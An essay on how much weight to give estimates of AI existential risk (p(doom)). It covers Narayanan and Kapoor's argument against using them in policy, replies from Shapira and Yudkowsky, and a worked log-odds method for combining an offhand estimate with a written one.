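People have to decide now how much to rely on estimates they can't check. Some would keep both offhand and considered estimates out of policy. Others think a rough number is good enough to raise the alarm, and still others care only about the reasons behind a number. There is also an argument for trusting an offhand estimate more than a considered one.

### Using neither to make policy

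In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor ask how a forecaster could convince a sceptic that a probability is right. The forecaster could count similar past events, as a car insurer does, or calculate the probability from a theory the sceptic accepts. If neither is possible, the forecaster could point to a good record on other questions.

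Counting and theory can help estimate the risk of a disaster that nobody has seen. Scientists have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts, so they can extrapolate to how often a huge one should happen. Data from nuclear weapons tests help them work out how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. The outcome of AI depends on future inventions and on what governments do, and nobody has a tested theory of either.

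To show that a good record wouldn't help, Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event they forecast. One always reports it. The other never reports less than 1%, and so overstates every rarer risk, some of them enormously. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first forecaster scores better under a logarithmic scoring rule, and about a trillion under the Brier score.

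These totals are so large partly because the two forecasters predict different events, and luck outweighs the small difference in their skill. If both answered the same questions, most of the luck would cancel out and roughly 100,000 questions would be enough. If every question concerned an event with a true probability below 1%, about a thousand would be enough. So researchers could in principle identify someone who exaggerates small risks. But they would still have to assume that skill at forecasting other rare events carries over to AI extinction, and Narayanan and Kapoor see no evidence for that.

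Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a government that limits people's freedom owes them reasons, and that an expert's guess isn't much of a reason. If it banned companies from releasing AI models for anyone to download, for example, people who benefit from such models would lose something now because of a risk estimate nobody can justify. They don't object to academics making these forecasts or companies using them. They republished the essay in 2026 because they thought the latest estimates were no more rigorous than those of 2024.

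Shapira replied to the original in a 52-minute episode of Doom Debates, *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024). In the show notes he accused Narayanan and Kapoor of misunderstanding "the basics of Bayesian epistemology". The charge doesn't really fit, because they largely accept that people can give probabilities to one-off events, and object to governments acting on these particular estimates.

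Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible, and they reject restrictions on AI development as likely to increase the risk. A reader of the essay found this point weaker, asking how they could be confident that restrictions would do so if nobody can estimate the risk, and whether policies should also have to work if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on people who want restrictions, which may be a fair rule for a debate but doesn't reduce the risk.

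Even they don't treat all estimates alike. They want forecasters to explain their method and evidence, and they praise the 2022 tournament for its openness. They think policymakers should ignore surveys that only collect numbers from researchers. By that standard, a considered estimate might at least deserve some attention.

### Rough numbers as an alarm

In a December 2023 interview, *Who Was Liron Shapira BEFORE Doom Debates?*, Shapira gave his p(doom) as 50% by 2040 and said he could equally call it 10 to 90%. The range reflects the different futures he can imagine, including one in which countries agree to stop AI. But weighing the pros and cons of a decision requires a single probability, so he uses 50%.

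Shapira suggests that people who say he made his number up start with a very low one, such as 0.01%, and raise it gradually. Hardly anyone would defend 0.01%, because it is too easy to think of plausible ways for AI to go wrong. As they raise the number, they will reach a range where it seems vague but they can't do better. Shapira doesn't mind where in that range they stop. When Vitalik Buterin gave 10%, Shapira was content with that and didn't want to "nitpick 10 versus 50".

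Even rough estimates can distinguish people whose views are far apart. When the physicist Max Tegmark debated the policy writer Dean Ball on Shapira's show, Tegmark put the probability of doom above 90% and Ball put it below 0.1%. Their estimates were at least 9.1 apart in log-odds, and Shapira thought this gap explained most of their disagreement about policy.

Whether people who put the risk at 10% and 50% should act similarly depends on the action's downsides. Suppose a treaty would remove the risk from AI but had a 20% chance of starting a war that would be just as bad. Signing it would make sense for someone at 50% but not for someone at 10%. Both would make the same decision about a measure with little downside, such as more safety testing, and so might someone at 1%. In his episode with Liam Robins, Shapira discussed policies that are worth having at every level of p(doom). Narayanan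 and Kapoor want governments to look for similar policies, though they think Shapira's numbers are worthless.

In a discussion on cognitive scientist Gary Marcus's newsletter, a doctoral researcher who models AI risk recommends judging how precise an estimate needs to be by first working out at what probability one would decide differently, because p(doom) matters only in relation to specific decisions. Someone who would support a measure at any risk above 2% has no reason to argue about whether the risk is 10% or 50%.

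Shapira's case also assumes that a 10% risk alarms people, which isn't always true. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, said she was a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor remark that this is about a thousand times higher than anything they would call techno-optimism. Although they want policymakers to do without such numbers, their remark implies a definite limit of around 0.015%.

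### Reasons without totals

Eliezer Yudkowsky has one of the highest p(doom)s on any list, but he wishes people would stop asking for the number. *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* reproduces his complaint that he spent two decades telling people not to trade AI timelines at parties, and they then started trading p(doom) instead. He wants probabilities conditional on what people do about AI. He points out that two people with the same number can have very different ideas of what will happen, and that most people were never trained to express a belief as a probability. He also suspects that forcing an intuition into a number can damage it.

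He would rather ask what minimum policy would be necessary and sufficient to prevent extinction. Readers saw problems with this question too, and asked whose policy he meant, whether several measures could count as one, and how low the risk would have to be before extinction counted as prevented. One compared it to asking in 1920 for the policy that would keep Germany from invading France for the next fifty years.

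The same post quotes Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, who refused to give an interviewer his p(doom). He wasn't confident in his answer and thought the habit of asking for off-the-cuff numbers makes them seem more important than they are. Gold thinks people at AI companies should explain how things could go wrong and leave out the percentage. Cosmos Institute's essay recommends working with testable claims, such as whether a certain kind of training makes models deceptive. It adds that governments already prepare for pandemics without a headline probability. It also argues that institutions can fund several approaches at once, start with the cheapest reversible measures and set thresholds for observable harms.

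Reasons are easier to check than totals, but on their own they don't show how much they matter. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) writes the total as a formula:

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

Here p₁ is the probability that somebody builds transformative AI, and p₂ is the probability that it then takes over. After a takeover, people are safe only if the AI is both well aligned and corrigible, meaning that people can still correct it. The probability that it is misaligned is p₃, and the probability that it is well aligned but incorrigible is p₄. All four probabilities depend on the time period considered.

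Suppose someone gives these steps 80%, 50%, 30% and 20%, for a total of 17.6%. A new result then convinces them that misalignment is twice as likely, and their total rises to 27.2%. If they had put the chance of a takeover at 5%, the same result would have raised their total from 1.8% to 2.7%. Someone who ignores the totals can see that misalignment has become more likely, but not whether the risk has risen by one percentage point or ten. One of Yudkowsky's readers said it would be "crazy" to discuss the risk of a takeover without ever giving a bottom-line estimate.

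*In partial defence of p(doom)* suggests a compromise, asking for the number because it leads naturally to "why?". It says that the reasons are what's interesting in such a conversation, not the calibration. That seems right, as long as people do go on to ask. It also says that someone at a leading AI company who answers less than 1% probably doesn't know the arguments. That would be wrong about Ben Garfinkel, who knew them well when he gave 0.1 to 1%.

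For readers who have the time, the reasons behind an estimate deserve most of the attention. Readers can use the overall probability to see which reasons matter most and whether the author's beliefs are consistent. *Stop talking about p(doom)* sensibly recommends describing exactly which future events the probability covers, and using ordinary language with people who aren't used to probabilities.

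### Whether an unguarded number is more sincere

If executives at AI companies soften what they tell the press, as Jacob Coxon claimed when he resigned from Anthropic, an offhand estimate they give in conversation may be closer to what they believe than one they have prepared.

Some evidence supports this. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes Samuel Marks, who leads a research team at Anthropic, as saying that more senior employees are generally more concerned. Marks was posting in a personal capacity (Fortune, 2026). Axios' journalists had also spoken to dozens of people inside the AI companies over several months and thought they sounded increasingly frightened. Geoffrey Hinton also gives interviewers a lower figure than his own reasoning suggests, but out of respect for other people's opinions, not to sound sensible.

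Coxon seems to have meant what he wrote. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he had been at Anthropic for four months and gave up equity that would have vested after six. He still owns equity in OpenAI, so he retains some financial interest in the industry. Fortune (2026) quotes the journalist Taylor Lorenz, who accused him of "vagueposting" because he gave no specific examples of negligence that anyone could correct.

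People speaking off the cuff are under pressure too, because a frightening number attracts more attention than a reassuring one. Yudkowsky says that p(doom) works socially like an astrological sign, and Narayanan and Kapoor think that a high one has become a way to show commitment to AI safety. *Stop talking about p(doom)* mentions a Twitter joke that effective altruists whose p(doom) is too low can no longer join the cuddle pile. Critics of Anthropic and OpenAI say that the companies exaggerate the danger to raise their valuations and to bring in regulation that would favour them. If the critics are right, an executive could choose an alarming number as strategically as a calm one.

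So people may still shift an offhand estimate toward what their listeners want to hear. A direct test would be to ask the same people the same question on the record and in an anonymous survey. If their anonymous answers were consistently higher, Coxon would be right that people soften their estimates on the record, and the size of the difference would show how much to correct for. Until someone measures that difference, spontaneity is a poor reason to prefer an estimate, and even a sincere estimate may be wrong.

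### Combining a spoken and a written number

Suppose someone says 30% in an interview and writes 10% in a paper. A reader who wants one estimate of what that person believes should first check that both numbers refer to the same event, period and condition. If they don't, and the person hasn't given enough information to convert one into the other, the reader should treat them as separate estimates.

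If they do match, the reader can convert both to log-odds and take a weighted average, giving more weight to the steadier number. Let σ₁ be the typical size of the noise in the spoken number, measured as a standard deviation in log-odds, and σ₂ the same for the written one. If the two lots of noise are independent and the spoken number has weight w, the noise variance of the average is

w²σ₁² + (1 − w)²σ₂².

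This is smallest when each number's weight is proportional to one over its noise variance:

w = (1/σ₁²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

The assumed noise for the spoken number is 0.7 in log-odds, because Paul Christiano's day-to-day range of 33% to 66% extends about that far on either side of 50%. The assumed noise for the written number is half that, 0.35. Experiments on ordinary forecasts suggest that training and discussion reduce noise, so a written number should be steadier, but the halving is only a guess.

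| | Spoken | Written |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 30% | 10% |
| Log-odds | −0.85 | −2.20 |
| Noise | 0.7 | 0.35 |
| One over the noise variance | 2.04 | 8.16 |
| Weight | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The weighted average is 0.2 × (−0.85) + 0.8 × (−2.20) = −1.93, which converts back to a probability of about 13%. The noise in the average is 0.31, slightly less than the noise in the written number alone.

The answer depends heavily on the noise values. Joe Carlsmith's written estimate varied by about 1.2 in log-odds on either side of the middle. With noise of 1.2 in the written number and 0.7 in the spoken one, the written number would get a weight of only 0.25 and the combined estimate would be 23%. Some of Carlsmith's variation came from his considering different things, so 1.2 probably overstates the noise in a finished report.

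The method also assumes that the person's estimates aren't biased up or down. If someone believes 30% but always writes 10% to sound sensible, every written estimate is 1.35 too low in log-odds. Weighting by noise would then favour the written estimates because they are consistent, even though they misrepresent what the person believes.

### What an outsider learns about the risk

The 13% is an estimate of what one person believes. Both numbers came from that person, so they share whatever the person gets wrong about AI. Suppose this shared error has a typical size of 1.5 in log-odds. It adds 1.5² to the variance whatever the weights are, so it doesn't change which weights are best. But it makes the 13% a less precise estimate of the risk itself.

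| Numbers used | Estimate | Noise | Total uncertainty | Range, one standard deviation either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken only | 30% | 0.70 | 1.66 | 8–69% |
| Written only | 10% | 0.35 | 1.54 | 2–34% |
| Both | 13% | 0.31 | 1.53 | 3–40% |

With the spoken number alone, total uncertainty is √(1.5² + 0.7²) ≈ 1.66. Adding the written number lowers it only to √(1.5² + 0.31²) ≈ 1.53. Even if thinking longer removed all the noise, the uncertainty would still be 1.5.

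That may be too optimistic. Narayanan and Kapoor note that the middle half of the AI experts' forecasts for extinction by 2100 in the 2022 tournament ran from 0.25% to 12%. That range spans 4.0 in log-odds, which would give a bell curve a standard deviation of about 3. If the common error were 3, adding the written number would lower total uncertainty only from 3.08 to 3.02.

Most listeners also have their own view. Suppose an outsider starts at 2% with an uncertainty of 1.5, and their errors are independent of the speaker's. If they weight the estimates by total uncertainty, they would move to about 7% after hearing only the spoken 30%, about 4% after reading only the written 10%, and about 5% after learning both. In each case the speaker gets a little under half the weight. The outsider should care which number the speaker really believes, but the extra work behind the written one barely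 changes how much to trust the speaker about AI.

Asking a second person usually helps more. The first person's written number alone leaves an uncertainty of 1.54. Adding even an offhand number from a second person would reduce that to about 1.13 if the two people's errors were completely independent, or to about 1.35 if they shared half the variance of the common error, as people who have read the same authors might.

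### When to depart from the rule

A written number can be out of date. Suppose the written 10% is four years old, and the person's belief typically drifts by 0.5 in log-odds over a year. The drift adds 0.25 a year to the written number's variance, raising it from about 0.12 to 1.12, well above the spoken number's 0.49. The spoken 30% should then get about 70% of the weight, which raises the combined estimate to 22%. The case for favoring the spoken number is stronger if the person can name the evidence that changed their mind, as Christiano could in November 2026. Otherwise, the change may just be noise.

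Sometimes a spoken number just repeats an estimate from written work. If Carlsmith had told a podcaster "5%" soon after finishing his report, averaging that number with the report's would have counted one estimate twice and made it look better supported than it was. The written version is the better one to use because it includes the reasoning. Hinton has published no such reasoning for his 10 to 20%, so it remains one offhand estimate however often he repeats it.

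The two numbers may also answer different questions, as Christiano's 22% and 46% did in 2023 and Hinton's two estimates did in 2024. Averaging either man's pair would produce a number he gave for neither question. It is better to use the number that answers the question at hand.

### Questions to ask of a quoted figure

- What is supposed to happen, by when, and on what condition?
- Did the person come up with the number, or did an interviewer suggest it?
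- Is it a best guess, an upper or lower limit, or just an example?
- When did the person first say it, and have they given a different number since?
- Is there any written working, and does the number follow from it?
- Does it already take other people's opinions into account?
- What would the person have gained or lost by giving a higher or lower number?
- Would a number half as big, or twice as big, change what you do?
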